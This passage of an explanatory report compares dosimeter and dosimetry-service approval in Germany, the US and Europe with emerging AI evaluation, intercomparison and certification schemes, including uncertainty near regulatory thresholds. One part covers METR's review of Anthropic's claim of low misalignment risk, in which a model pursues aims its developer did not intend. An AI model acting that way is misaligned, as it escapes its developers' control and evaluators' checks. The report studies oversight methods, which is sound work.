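| The leaderboard's program | The likeliest full answer, including its text | 48.8% | 52.7% |

The leaderboard's program ranked Falcon-40B above LLaMA-65B, while the other two programs ranked it below. The leaderboard's score for LLaMA-65B was 0.77 times the score from HELM, yet a dosimetry service with a response of 0.77 would pass. Tolerances that suit dose records are therefore too wide for ranking AI models.

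A larger gap appeared on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, but the released version solved about 10% when Epoch AI tested it in April 2025. OpenAI had tested an earlier version of o3, may have given it more computing time, and had probably used a different set of problems. The two scores are therefore weak evidence of either laboratory's accuracy, because everyone in an intercomparison has to measure the same thing.

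Governments have begun to organise joint tests through groups such as NAAIMES, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It began in 2024 as a network of AI safety institutes and has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the European Union. In its first joint exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. The second put more than 6,000 translated prompts to two open-weight models in ten languages, covering topics such as privacy and violent crime. The strength of the models' safeguards varied by language, and human checks showed that the AI scorer's reliability did too. A worse score in one language could therefore come from the model or from the scorer.

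A third exercise dealt with AI agents. NAAIMES's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) reports that the United Kingdom, Singapore and Japan led the exercise, which covered risks including leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity. The participants mainly wanted to find problems in their methods, which is a sensible aim at this stage. But no institute could pass or fail, because nobody knew the correct score.

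### What the institutes have agreed on

In July 2026 the network published its first guidance on running automated tests, *Best Practice* (NAAIMES, 2026). Under this guidance, laboratories comparing models should always use the same scoring criteria and scorers. Whether they should also use the same prompts and settings depends on their aim, because a prompt that suits one model may prevent another from showing what it can do.

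The guidance also warns that the same model may perform noticeably differently depending on which company runs it, for example because one has compressed the weights or allows shorter inputs. Two laboratories could therefore test different systems under one model name. NAAIMES asks evaluators to record the provider, the model version and all the settings, to keep full logs, and to report a margin of uncertainty.

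Two of its recommendations would cause difficulties in a certification test. The first is to try a few tasks and check that the results are broadly consistent with published scores, including the developer's. This is a good way to detect a faulty set-up, but it is close to telling a dosimetry service the dose before it reads the badge. If the developer has published a score of 60%, a laboratory that gets 40% will look hard for a fault, but one that gets 60% because two errors cancel out will probably stop looking. The organisers of an intercomparison should withhold such scores until every laboratory has submitted its results.

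The other recommendation is to split a benchmark, using 70% to 80% of the tasks to tune prompts and settings and the remaining 20% to 30% for the final result. This keeps the final tasks out of tuning, but in a suite of 200 it leaves only 40 to 60 tasks for the final result. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that very large benchmarks need a smaller share for tuning. A certifier with a small suite would do better to tune on tasks from outside it.

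The guidance does not cover agents, trials of how much a model helps people, or the interpretation of results. It explains how to run a test but sets no limit on how far two laboratories' results may differ. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network will pay particular attention to agents in its next round of guidance.

### An intercomparison without a reference dose

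A blind exercise for AI laboratories could borrow much from EURADOS. A coordinator would give each laboratory access to several models under code names and vary the order between laboratories. Two models could be identical, to show how well a laboratory repeats its own results. Others could be weakened versions of the same model, and at least one should lack the property under test, like the unexposed neutron badges. The laboratories would submit their scores and uncertainties before learning which model was which.

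Blinding would be harder with models than with badges. A model's output may include its name or have a recognisable style, and a laboratory that recognises the model can look up its published scores. The coordinator could use unpublished versions that differ slightly in ability from the public ones, so that a guess based on a published score would often be wrong.

The more serious problem is that the coordinator would have no reference value for most capabilities and would have to compare each laboratory with the median of the group. With the IAEA's finger badges, that method would have hidden the fact that all three services read far too low. Their average responses at 45 degrees were 0.60, 0.67 and 0.72 of the true dose, but dividing these by their median gives 0.90, 1.00 and 1.07, which looks like excellent agreement. An AI intercomparison could likewise reveal a poor scaffold at one laboratory,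 but not if every laboratory used a poor one.

A blind comparison would help certifiers estimate the typical spread between competent laboratories, which they need to know and rarely do. Estimating it takes many participants. If all ten members of NAAIMES tested one model and their scores had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the 95% interval for the true spread would run from about 3.4 to 9.1 points, assuming the scores followed a normal distribution. With three laboratories and the same standard deviation, it would run from about 2.6 to 31 points.

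### A score of 46% against a limit of 50%

Suppose that a regulator requires extra safeguards for any model that can complete at least 50% of a defined class of hacking tasks. A laboratory draws 200 tasks at random from that class, and the model completes 92 of them, or 46%. The standard error, which describes the typical error from the choice of tasks, is

√(0.46 × 0.54 / 200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points

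The 95% interval extends about two standard errors either side of the score, from 39% to 53%, and includes the limit of 50%. A model with a true rate of exactly 50% would score 46% or less in about one in seven such tests, so the result does not rule out a model at the limit.

Whether the model needs safeguards depends on the rule for deciding what to do with a score this close to the limit. Under a face-value rule, any score below 50% passes. Under a safety margin, the score has to be far enough below the limit that a model at the limit would rarely score that low. Here, a pass mark of 44% would let through a model whose true score is exactly 50% about one time in 20. A regulator could instead put the burden of proof on itself and act only if the score were clearly above the limit, at 56% or more. Police forces similarly subtract a tolerance from a speed camera's reading before they issue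 a fine.

| Decision rule | Verdict on 46% | Chance that a model at 52% escapes safeguards | Chance that a model at 42% gets them needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face value: pass below 50% | Passes | 26% | 1% |
| Safety margin: pass at 44% or less | Does not pass | 1% | 26% |
| Proof of excess: pass below 56% | Passes | 86% | Under 0.1% |

The choice among these rules depends on which mistake is worse, so statistics alone can't settle it. For a model that might help someone attack a hospital, missing a danger is probably worse than requiring unnecessary safeguards, so a safety margin makes sense. The margin also gives the developer a reason to pay for a larger test. At the same 5% risk, a score of 46% would be low enough to pass with about 420 tasks, but with only 40 tasks the model would have to score about 37% or less. The tasks added to the original 200 have to be new, not repeats.

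Adding tasks does not remove the differences between laboratories. If these differences have a standard deviation of 5 points, the combined standard error for 200 tasks is √(3.5² + 5²), or 6.1 points, and the pass mark falls to 40%. An unlimited number of tasks would raise the pass mark only to about 42%. A laboratory that calculates its margin from the number of tasks alone will make the margin too small, and it cannot know by how much without intercomparisons.

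Radiation protection usually treats the recorded dose as the true dose, although the errors are much larger than these. This is tolerable for three reasons. Most monitored workers receive far less than the limit, so even a large error seldom changes what happens to them. A worker's annual dose is often the sum of 12 monthly readings, and if the monthly doses were similar, independent errors of 20% in each would partly cancel, leaving an error of about 6% in the total. The assumed risk also rises gradually, so a worker at 21 mSv is in little more danger than one at 19 mSv. A decision to release a model has none of these protections, because it may rest on a single test of a model close to the threshold, and nobody can recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

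Some risks have no score from which to calculate a margin. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models, as of July, posed a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and less because of their training and safeguards. But it judged the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and doubted that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one.

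METR's position resembles the score of 46%, because the best estimate is on the safe side of the line but the upper bound may not be. A regulator using the face-value rule would accept Anthropic's claim, while one that required a safety margin would ask for more evidence. That evidence will be needed more over time, because METR's main reason for agreeing with Anthropic weakens with each more capable model.

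## How dosimeters and dosimetry services are approved in law

A rule for readings close to a limit is of little use until the law establishes which readings it accepts. The law can approve the instrument or the laboratory that reads it. Germany starts by approving the instrument, and its national metrology institute examines each design before anyone may use it for legal purposes. The United States starts by approving the laboratory, which it calls a processor, and lets the laboratory choose its own badges.

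### Germany: the instrument

Germany's institute, the Physikalisch-Technische Bundesanstalt (PTB), must examine the type of every photon dosimeter covered by the ordinance under the Measurement and Verification Act, including those that monitor a place instead of a person. For whole-body dosimeters, the law covers only Hp(10), according to PTB's *Personendosimeter zur Messung der Tiefen-, Augenlinsen- und Oberflächen-Personendosis* (2018). It covers only the dose at a depth of 3 mm for dosimeters worn near the eye, and at 0.07 mm for those worn on the hand. If a chest dosimeter also displays a skin dose, the law does not cover that reading.

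The applicant, usually the manufacturer, sends PTB a general order form with an annex, and PTB charges according to its price list. The application also determines how much PTB has to test. The German Commission on Radiological Protection explains that the examination must cover at least the minimum ranges of dose, energy and angle, and that a manufacturer may request other ranges.

PTB has separate requirements for software. *Basic requirements on area dosemeters* (Zutz, 2017) describes them for instruments that monitor a place. The manufacturer must follow a guide from WELMEC, a European organisation for legal metrology, and protect both the program and the stored calibration parameters against accidental or deliberate changes. If a dosimeter needs a calibration factor of 1.09 and someone changes the stored value to 0.90, every dose it reports will be 17% too low, even though the detector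 works perfectly.

PTB irradiates sample dosimeters in ISO's reference fields and compares their relative response with limits like those of the IEC. It also checks how much repeated readings of the same dose vary. For Hp(10), the standard deviation of these readings may be up to 15% of the mean at doses below 0.1 mSv. Above that dose, the limit falls linearly to 5% at 1.1 mSv. PTB also exposes eye dosimeters to beta particles from krypton-85, hardly any of which can reach a depth of 3 mm. The dosimeter's reading may be no more than 10% of the dose those particles give to the skin.

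A successful design goes on PTB's public list, but this alone does not make any particular dosimeter legal. Zutz describes a second step for legally relevant measurements, which is to examine each dosimeter.

A worker's official dose also has to come through an appointed monitoring service. In 2011, before the present Act, the German Commission required a service to be able to evaluate official badges within one working day of their arrival. The service also had to approve any electronic system whose readings it would turn into official doses, and the data had to reach it intact. Germany therefore approves both services and devices, and a device with an unapproved design is not acceptable even if a good laboratory evaluates it.

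### The United States: the processor

The American rule, *§ 20.1501 General* (1991) in the eCFR, covers badges that need processing and that NRC licensees use to show compliance with the dose limits. The processor that reads them must hold current accreditation from NVLAP, NIST's accreditation programme, and approval for the type of radiation closest to what the worker encounters. The rule exempts badges for the hands and feet, and pocket ionisation chambers, which are small gas-filled tubes that lose electric charge as radiation passes through.

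*Dosimetry LAP Handbook* (Gladhill, Horlick and colleagues, 1985) describes the accreditation procedure from the programme's early years. NIST has since written new handbooks and the radiation categories have changed, but processors still undergo proficiency tests and a site visit.

The processor applied and paid a fee based on how many sites, badge models and radiation categories it wanted to include. It had to keep up-to-date documents on how it trained staff, calibrated its readers, tracked badges and dealt with damaged ones, and on what staff would do when the data suggested a problem.

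For each badge model and category, the processor then sent 15 badges to an independent testing laboratory, in three batches a month apart. The laboratory exposed the badges to known doses and returned them, and the processor reported the doses it measured. In the five categories for everyday exposure to photons and beta particles, the laboratory did not reveal a badge's category, so the processor had to work out from the badge's signals whether it had received X-rays, gamma rays, beta particles or a mixture before calculating a dose.

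A processor that attempted at least four of these five categories and failed one had to retake it and two others, without knowing in advance which two. This made it risky to adjust the dose calculation to fix, say, beta readings without checking how the change affected X-ray readings. The US Department of Energy (2025), which runs a similar programme for its own sites, requires a retest in every category if a processor changes its algorithm after a failure.

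The site visit normally took two days. The assessor was a specialist from the field rather than an NVLAP employee, and the processor could object to the choice of assessor. The assessor watched technicians at work and could pick a badge and follow its records from arrival to final report. Processors that were already accredited had 30 days to correct any deficiencies, while new applicants could ask for longer.

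Other experts then reviewed the whole file, and the government's standards bureau decided whether to accredit the processor. A successful processor received a certificate and a scope of accreditation, which listed the badge models and the radiation categories it could use them for. It had to use the same models and methods in its normal work as in the test.

| | Germany | United States |
|---|---|---|
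| Usual applicant | The manufacturer | The processor |
| Main evidence | PTB's measurements on samples of the design | The processor's own readings of blind doses |
| Further check | Each single dosimeter | A visit to the laboratory |
| What the approval covers | A design, within stated ranges | A laboratory, for stated badges and radiation types |
| Fault it may miss | A monitoring service's mistake in subtracting background | A weakness of the badge under conditions outside the test |

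A German type examination can cover many more radiation energies, angles and climatic conditions than a processor could practically test by post. The American test covers fewer conditions but, like an intercomparison, checks the whole dosimetry service.

### What accreditation changed

NVLAP started the dosimetry programme in 1982 at the NRC's request. Its aims, according to Gladhill and colleagues, were to make reported doses more accurate and to recognise competent processors. The NRC had reason to worry about accuracy, because many American processors had failed a draft of the performance standard in pilot tests that the University of Michigan ran for the agency in the late 1970s. In 1987 the NRC adopted a rule that made accreditation compulsory for its licensees.

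It is hard to say how much accreditation improved the readings. The 1985 handbook gives no pass rates, and even a comparison of pass rates before and after accreditation would overstate the improvement, because every accredited processor has passed by definition and those that never pass are left out of the figures.

Retests inflate the pass rate further. Under the 1985 rules, a processor that failed the test for accident doses could retake just that test, and had two years to pass. A processor with an even chance of passing each time had an 87.5% chance (1 − 0.5³) of passing at least once in three attempts, even if it changed nothing between them. Blind tests of the same processors before and after accreditation, run by someone with no power to accredit them, would provide better evidence.

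The test has become harder. In 1985 the testing laboratory irradiated every badge from straight ahead. *Debunking Myths and Urban Legends in Ionizing Radiation Dosimetry* (Passmore, 2023) shows that by 2023 the photon categories also included other angles. A badge that is accurate only when the radiation comes from the front could have passed the old test but might fail the new one.

### Reading the scope

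Accreditation also gave employers a public document to check before choosing a badge. Passmore, then chief technology officer of a dosimetry company, explains that each radiation category has a general test and several narrow ones. For photons, the general test covers energies above 20 keV, while one narrow test uses only caesium-137 and cobalt-60. A processor that passes the general test should be able to estimate the dose without knowing what radiation the worker was exposed to, but one that passes only a narrow test needs that information from the employer.

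Passmore lists 26 badge models from the main commercial processors, with their accreditation scopes as of September 2022. Eighteen were accredited in four or five categories. The other eight were accredited in three or fewer, and they included all five models that store or measure the dose electronically.

Some hospitals, for example, use technetium-99m generators to supply a radioactive tracer for medical scans. The generators emit beta particles as well as photons of 141, 740 and 778 keV. By Passmore's reading of the scopes, none of the five electronic models should have been used in such a hospital, nor should several of the passive badges, even though the hospital would still have been sending its badges to an accredited processor. Passmore's company competes with the makers of most of these badges and so has a commercial interest in this advice, but anyone can check it by comparing a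 badge's scope with the radiation in a workplace.

In 2014 the NRC issued a notice telling licensees to verify that their dosimetry was appropriate, after seeing that some were using badges unsuited to the radiation in their workplaces. Even with accreditation, workplaces still needed someone who understood the certificate.

### Dosimeters that need no processing

A scheme that approves processors is hard to apply to a dosimeter that does not need one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Individual Monitoring Devices* (2020) defines processing as a step, separate from the dosimeter's design, needed to extract the dose. Film and luminescent badges require this step, so their results depend on the processor's competence. An electronic dosimeter that sends its reading to a phone or computer needs no processing, and the NRC argues that its quality is "built into the design".

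This meant that most licensees could use such a dosimeter without an accredited processor. But separate rules expressly required an accredited processor for industrial radiographers (who photograph welds and castings with gamma rays or X-rays), operators of large irradiators, and well loggers (who lower radioactive sources into boreholes). These rules were intended to ensure accurate readings, but in effect they barred these groups from using the newer technology.

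In 2016 two trade associations for non-destructive testing petitioned the NRC to let radiographers use electronic dosimeters, partly to avoid delays. After certain incidents a radiographer has to stop work until someone determines the dose, and sending a badge away for processing could take three days or more. In 2018 the NRC told its staff not to penalise some uses of electronic dosimeters if the licensee met certain conditions. In March 2020 it issued a rule removing the requirement for all three groups, to take effect that June unless the NRC received serious objections.

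The NRC had reviewed published research, the experience of other licensees and the technical specifications of dosimeters on sale. It found no general performance problem and pointed out that workers in other industries already used these devices in similar radiation. This is reasonable evidence for lifting a ban, but it is much weaker evidence about any particular model than a type examination would provide, because the specifications come from manufacturers. One of the personal dosimeters in Vlahović and colleagues' collection of tests did not meet its own specifications.

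The American scheme has a gap because NVLAP accredits only processing. If the quality of an electronic dosimeter depends on its design, someone should examine the design. Passmore's list shows that some companies do obtain accreditation for electronic models, and a cautious employer can insist on it. Germany's type examination suits electronic dosimeters well, but the country still had to decide how their readings could become official. It made the monitoring service responsible for the data.

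### American changes in 2026

Two American rule changes in 2026 could easily be mistaken for changes to dosimeter approval. In March the NRC amended the section containing the accreditation rule, probably only to update a cross-reference. The section's paragraph on records of buried radioactivity now mentions part 53, the licensing framework for advanced reactors that the NRC completed that month, according to Nuclear News' *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (2026).

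The other is the radiation protection proposal of July 2026, which would also drop the "as low as is reasonably achievable" requirement. Kriha, Hill and Craddock (2026), in *NRC Proposes Overhaul of Radiation Protection Framework*, note that it would let licensees use preapproved "alternative dosimetry" without asking for an exemption each time. The NRC defines a dosimetry method as an approach for calculating the biological effects of radiation, and its list consists mostly of ICRP publications, not badges. A licensee could replace calculation methods based on recommendations from 1977 with newer ones. The dose on a worker's record might change, but an accredited processor would still have to read the badge, because the proposal does not change that rule.

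A licensee could also apply to use an unlisted method. It would have to show that the method suits its purpose, that research or a recognised standard supports it, and that a knowledgeable outsider could apply it and get similar results.

One proposed change would directly affect readings by letting licensees record some small doses only as below a threshold, without giving the number. This would save paperwork, but leave less information for anyone who later wanted to add up a worker's small doses. The comment period closed on 31 August. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) reported in July that the NRC expected to complete the rules "in the coming months".

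### Approved services in Europe

European Union law also focuses mainly on approving the service. Under the 2013 directive that sets the dose limits, approved dosimetry services should monitor workers individually, but member states decide what a service must do to gain approval. A country can therefore approve instruments as well, as Germany does, or rely mainly on checks of the service.

Britain has a similar arrangement. Under the Ionising Radiations Regulations 2017, employers must have an approved dosimetry service assess and record the doses of "classified" workers, a group that includes anyone likely to receive more than 6 mSv a year. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, approves these services and can limit an approval to certain functions, so one organisation may measure doses while another keeps the records.

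### What approval does not promise

The American programmes acknowledge their limits. Gladhill and colleagues say that accreditation is a finding of competence and "not a guarantee" of a laboratory's performance or data. Processors must tell clients that accreditation is not government approval of a product. The Department of Energy's 2025 standard goes further, stating that the programme does not evaluate whether a site can measure doses accurately in its workplaces. The hardest judgement is left to the employer, because each site has to choose test categories that represent the radiation its workers meet.

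That judgement can matter a great deal for neutron doses. In 2023, according to Passmore, NVLAP offered only one kind of neutron field, from a californium source whose neutrons had been slowed down. In the European intercomparison of 2022, albedo badges had an average response of 3.68 in a field of that kind and 0.85 in the field of a bare californium source. If a processor adjusted a badge with these average responses to read correctly in the slowed field, the badge would show only about 23% of the true dose from the bare source (0.85 / 3.68), though individual badges differ from the averages. A processor could therefore pass the test honestly and still under-record a worker's neutron dose by this much, unless it knew about the bare source and corrected for it.

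German approval has limits too. PTB's usual tests use continuous radiation, and Zutz warns that electronic dosimeters may give badly wrong readings, or fail completely, in pulsed radiation. Separate tests for pulsed radiation allow the pulses to change a dosimeter's response by up to 20%. The results hold only for the pulse conditions tested, so no dosimeter gets a general approval for pulsed radiation. If a plant uses a dosimeter outside its approved ranges, the German Commission expects the plant's radiation protection supervisor to collect data on the dosimeter's response and judge whether it is suitable.

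### What strict and differing rules cost

Approval also makes some dosimeters more expensive or keeps them off the market. EURAMET reported in 2025 that requirements for type tests, traceability, verification and dosimetry services differ widely across Europe. Some countries do not enforce the international standards, and some require only part of the testing. Countries also apply the WELMEC software guide inconsistently.

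Each additional national requirement shrinks the market for a manufacturer that meets it. If a special version of a dosimeter costs €200,000 to develop and test (an invented figure), that adds €10 to the price of each unit when the manufacturer sells 20,000, but €400 when it sells 500. If sales are too low, the manufacturer stops offering it. According to EURAMET, some countries with stricter rules have no compliant dosimeter for certain tasks, such as measuring low-energy X-rays. Authorities there have to tolerate an unapproved instrument or go without the measurement, and either choice defeats the purpose of the rule.

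When a contractor takes a job in another country, records of earlier doses may not transfer easily, because national dose registers are often incompatible and countries use very different monitoring systems. Annual limits apply to the total dose from all jobs, so a missing record could let someone exceed the limit without any single badge showing it.

As a remedy, EURAMET proposes a common set of minimum requirements with validated test methods. In 2025 it invited research proposals to develop them, with up to €1.3 million of EU money for the chosen project. A common minimum would give manufacturers a larger market. It would not necessarily weaken testing, since some countries now do only part of it, but the strictest countries would have to decide which of their extra requirements make readings more accurate and which only make dosimeters harder to buy.

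## Who could approve AI evaluations, and what exists so far

Germany starts by approving the dosimeter, and the United States by approving the laboratory that reads it. Certifying AI may mean approving the evaluation suite, the laboratory that runs it, the individual assessor, or the AI product itself. Approving the product is a different kind of decision from the others, more like licensing an X-ray machine than approving the badge that measures its radiation.

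### What an approver would examine

To approve a suite, an authority would check how it defines the quantity it measures and who holds its secret tasks, run a type test on a panel of reference models, and estimate how often the suite misses a dangerous model. Neither the European Union nor the United States has a legal procedure for this. The closest private example is AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, whose grades have no legal force. MLCommons keeps half of the 24,000 prompts secret and grades each model against reference models. A model graded "good" gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many unsafe answers as the reference.

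Laboratories can already be accredited under the international standard ISO/IEC 17025. An accreditation body checks that the laboratory has validated its methods, estimated its uncertainty and done well in intercomparisons. NVLAP, which accredits American dosimetry processors, uses this standard.

ISO/IEC 17025 lets a laboratory trace its results to a clearly described procedure when a calibration chain ending in a physical unit is not possible. Users must accept the procedure as fit for the purpose, and comparisons with other laboratories must support it. An AI evaluation score defined by its procedure, as octane number is, could therefore qualify. The standard also lets a developer's own laboratory gain accreditation if it manages the risks to its impartiality, so accreditation alone does not guarantee that a tester is independent.

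Some laboratories already hold this accreditation for testing one kind of AI. iBeta, a private company in Colorado, is accredited through NVLAP for biometrics testing, and its staff try to fool face-recognition systems with photographs and masks. The quantity being measured is fairly clear, because an attack either gets past the system or does not. Tests of whether a language model can plan a cyberattack are much harder to define, and METR and AISI built their reputations in that field without accreditation.

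Approving individual assessors means checking their knowledge and conduct, as professional bodies do for accountants. ISACA, an association of IT auditors, has offered a credential in AI auditing since 2025. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also started with individuals. It planned a code of ethics and a skills framework that could later support professional certification, on the grounds that standards were not yet mature enough to accredit whole firms. Keir Starmer's government published the roadmap, and a later government may choose differently.

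Product schemes are the most common, but most of them examine how a company works. Since 2021, LNE, the French metrology laboratory, has certified the processes companies use to design, develop, evaluate and maintain AI. ISO/IEC 42001, another popular basis for certificates, covers how a company manages AI. Neither certificate requires a test of whether the company's model can break into a network.

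| Approved item | What the approver examines | Existing schemes | What approval may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suite | Definition, type test, miss rate, secrecy of tasks | Private benchmarks, no legal approval in the EU or US | A laboratory that sets the model up badly |
| Laboratory | Methods, staff, uncertainty, intercomparisons | ISO/IEC 17025, so far mainly for narrower AI tests | A sound procedure that measures the wrong thing |
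| Assessor | Knowledge, experience, conduct | Professional credentials | Poor tools or too little access to the model |
| Product | The company's processes, sometimes test results | LNE certification, ISO/IEC 42001, European conformity assessment | Dangerous abilities that nobody tested for |

### Europe's link to legal metrology

The EU's AI Act explicitly links AI benchmarks to legal metrology, the regulation of measuring instruments. Article 15 requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods in cooperation with "metrology and benchmarking authorities". Recital 74, an explanatory passage in the Act, mentions two legal metrology directives, one for weighing machines and one for other measuring instruments, such as petrol pumps.

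The duty is weak, because the Commission only has to encourage this work "as appropriate". Providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those that sort job applications, have a firmer duty. Their systems must reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and they must declare that level and the metrics in the instructions for use. Providers choose the metrics, subject to whatever the standards eventually require. This is like letting each dosimeter manufacturer decide whether to state its errors in Hp(10) or in some other quantity.

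These rules do not apply yet. Article 15 takes effect on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other European laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The dates come from an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to its opening recitals, compliance was harder than expected because standards were late and national bodies were slow to be created.

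The standards come from CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they adopted exceptional measures in October 2025 to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026. One measure was to have a small group of experts finish six of the most delayed drafts.

In July 2026 they published the first, EN 18286, which CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes as a standard for quality management systems. It became applicable on 14 October, according to the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert, after the Commission cited it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows a cited standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity", as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains, which means authorities presume that the company meets the legal requirements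 the standard covers. EN 18286 covers how a company organises its work, so it can require a procedure for testing accuracy without defining accuracy or setting a minimum level.

The amending law also affects who may approve AI products. Member states appoint organisations called notified bodies to check products before sale. Under certain conditions, bodies already appointed for products such as medical devices may assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026. That period ends about six months before the rules for such products apply, so a body that wants to continue needs a separate designation under the AI Act. The Commission will itself assess AI systems that its AI Office supervises and that need outside assessment. All of these assessors would approve products, and the law still has no procedure for approving the evaluation suites they might use.

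General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under separate rules. Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful ones to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Until a European standard provides such protocols, developers can rely on a Code of Practice that the Commission has endorsed. Under the Code, they should normally bring in "adequately qualified" independent evaluators. They may do without them if the model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they find nobody suitable after a proper search, such as a public call open for 20 working days.

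This exception gives accreditation a practical use. A public register of accredited laboratories would let the Commission challenge a developer's claim that nobody is qualified. Without one, the developer first judges whether anybody qualifies, and it has some interest in deciding that nobody does. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines. It can also evaluate a model itself and appoint independent experts to help, which is the closest Europe has to an official AI measurement.

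### What metrology institutes already do

Several of the institutes that maintain physical standards have started work on AI. LNE has laboratories for testing AI-controlled machines in simulated and physical surroundings, and it belongs to INESIA, the AI evaluation and security institute that the French government set up in 2025. Testing machines suits a metrology laboratory well because a robot's distance from an obstacle, unlike a language model's honesty, has a true value in metres.

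Zeuner and Couvreur (2025), of the Swiss metrology institute METAS, propose in *Metrological AI Reliability Verification* that AI used in measurement should be verified before use and periodically afterwards. Their scheme covers AI that helps produce a measurement, which could include software that infers photon energy from a badge's signals, but it does not cover evaluation suites that measure an AI model.

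The scheme has 15 testing steps, one for each of three areas (the operating environment, the AI's behaviour and the user's competence) in each of five phases from design to disposal. At every step, the tester checks whether the properties that matter are still intact. The general version lists transparency, fairness, beneficence, accountability and privacy, and Zeuner and Couvreur would add properties such as low uncertainty for a measuring application. They were still developing the scheme in 2025 and gave no test results, so it is mainly useful as a checklist.

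They also mention TraCIM, an existing service that AI evaluators could copy more directly. Through it, Germany's PTB supplies test data for checking the software that turns raw measurements into results. A manufacturer runs its program on the data and returns the answers, and PTB compares them with reference answers worked out in advance. An authority could check an AI scorer in much the same way by collecting, say, 1,000 model outputs that experts had already judged, sending them to the scorer without the verdicts, and counting how often the scorer disagreed with the experts. The experts' verdicts would be less certain than PTB's reference answers, and a developer could train a scorer on the collection if it leaked. But the scorer would have a reference to be checked against, which the rest of the suite lacks.

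### Secret benchmarks and unnamed auditors in the United States

The American government has chosen voluntary testing, mostly out of public view. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order under which the government may examine the national security risks of the most advanced models for up to a month before release, if the developer agrees (Newsday, 2026). A summary of the order, the Executive Office of the President's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, says it provides for classified benchmarking.

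Secrecy keeps developers from training on the tasks, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests measure what officials think they measure. Dosimetry intercomparisons hide the doses but not the quantity being measured or the pass rule. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), sent by a group of advocates in September, asked the president to publish the framework behind the order. The Information reported in November that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework. The government could similarly publish its definitions and pass rules while keeping the tasks secret.

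Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which deals with the companies' own controls. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces much of the text. Each company is to have internal controls over its models' capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks those controls, an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

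The outside auditor assesses whether the controls "are operating as intended". An auditor could truthfully report that a company ran every planned test and responded to all alarms, even if the tests were too easy to raise any. The equivalent audit in dosimetry would check that staff wore their badges and that someone read them, but not whether the readings were correct.

The accord also sets no qualifications for assessors, no test of their independence and no rules for conflicts of interest, as Avani Desai, who runs the assessment firm Schellman, points out in *Schellman CEO* (2026). Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Schellman sells accredited AI assurance and would gain from a rule requiring it, as the article discloses, but her point is correct and anyone can confirm it by reading the accord.

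In December the companies agreed to the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company should form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for setting the standards against which anyone could judge the controls. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that there is no deadline for completing an audit and no definition of the "critical areas" that the controls should cover.

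Nobody can enforce any of this as a regulation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements. The White House task force that oversees it has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026). *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force's chairman may let the industry set up its own standards organisation. American stockbrokers also have a self-regulatory body, but a federal agency with legal powers supervises it and must approve most of its rules. An AI body without such a supervisor could set the pass mark for its own members.

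State laws have focused on disclosure. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year. They must publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to what extent outside evaluators took part. A developer could comply by reporting that no outside evaluator took part. New York's RAISE Act follows a similar approach and is due to take effect in January 2027.

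Some bills go further. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits. Developers would therefore have had a legal incentive to prefer lenient assessors. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft from June 2026, contains a subtitle on independent verification and a section on the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the NIST unit that tests AI models.

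### A pass mark of 95% in China

In China, a test score already affects whether a company may offer a chatbot to the public. Since 2023, providers of generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to assess the security of those services and register with the authorities. The Cyberspace Administration of China counted 346 registered services by the end of March 2025. The assessment follows a 2024 technical document that became a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, in November 2025. The standard is only recommended, but providers have good reason to follow it because regulators use its requirements in registration.

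The standard lists 31 risks, ranging from threats to state power to discrimination and breaches of privacy, and sets numerical requirements for testing them.

| Test | Minimum question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable answers across all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the service should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
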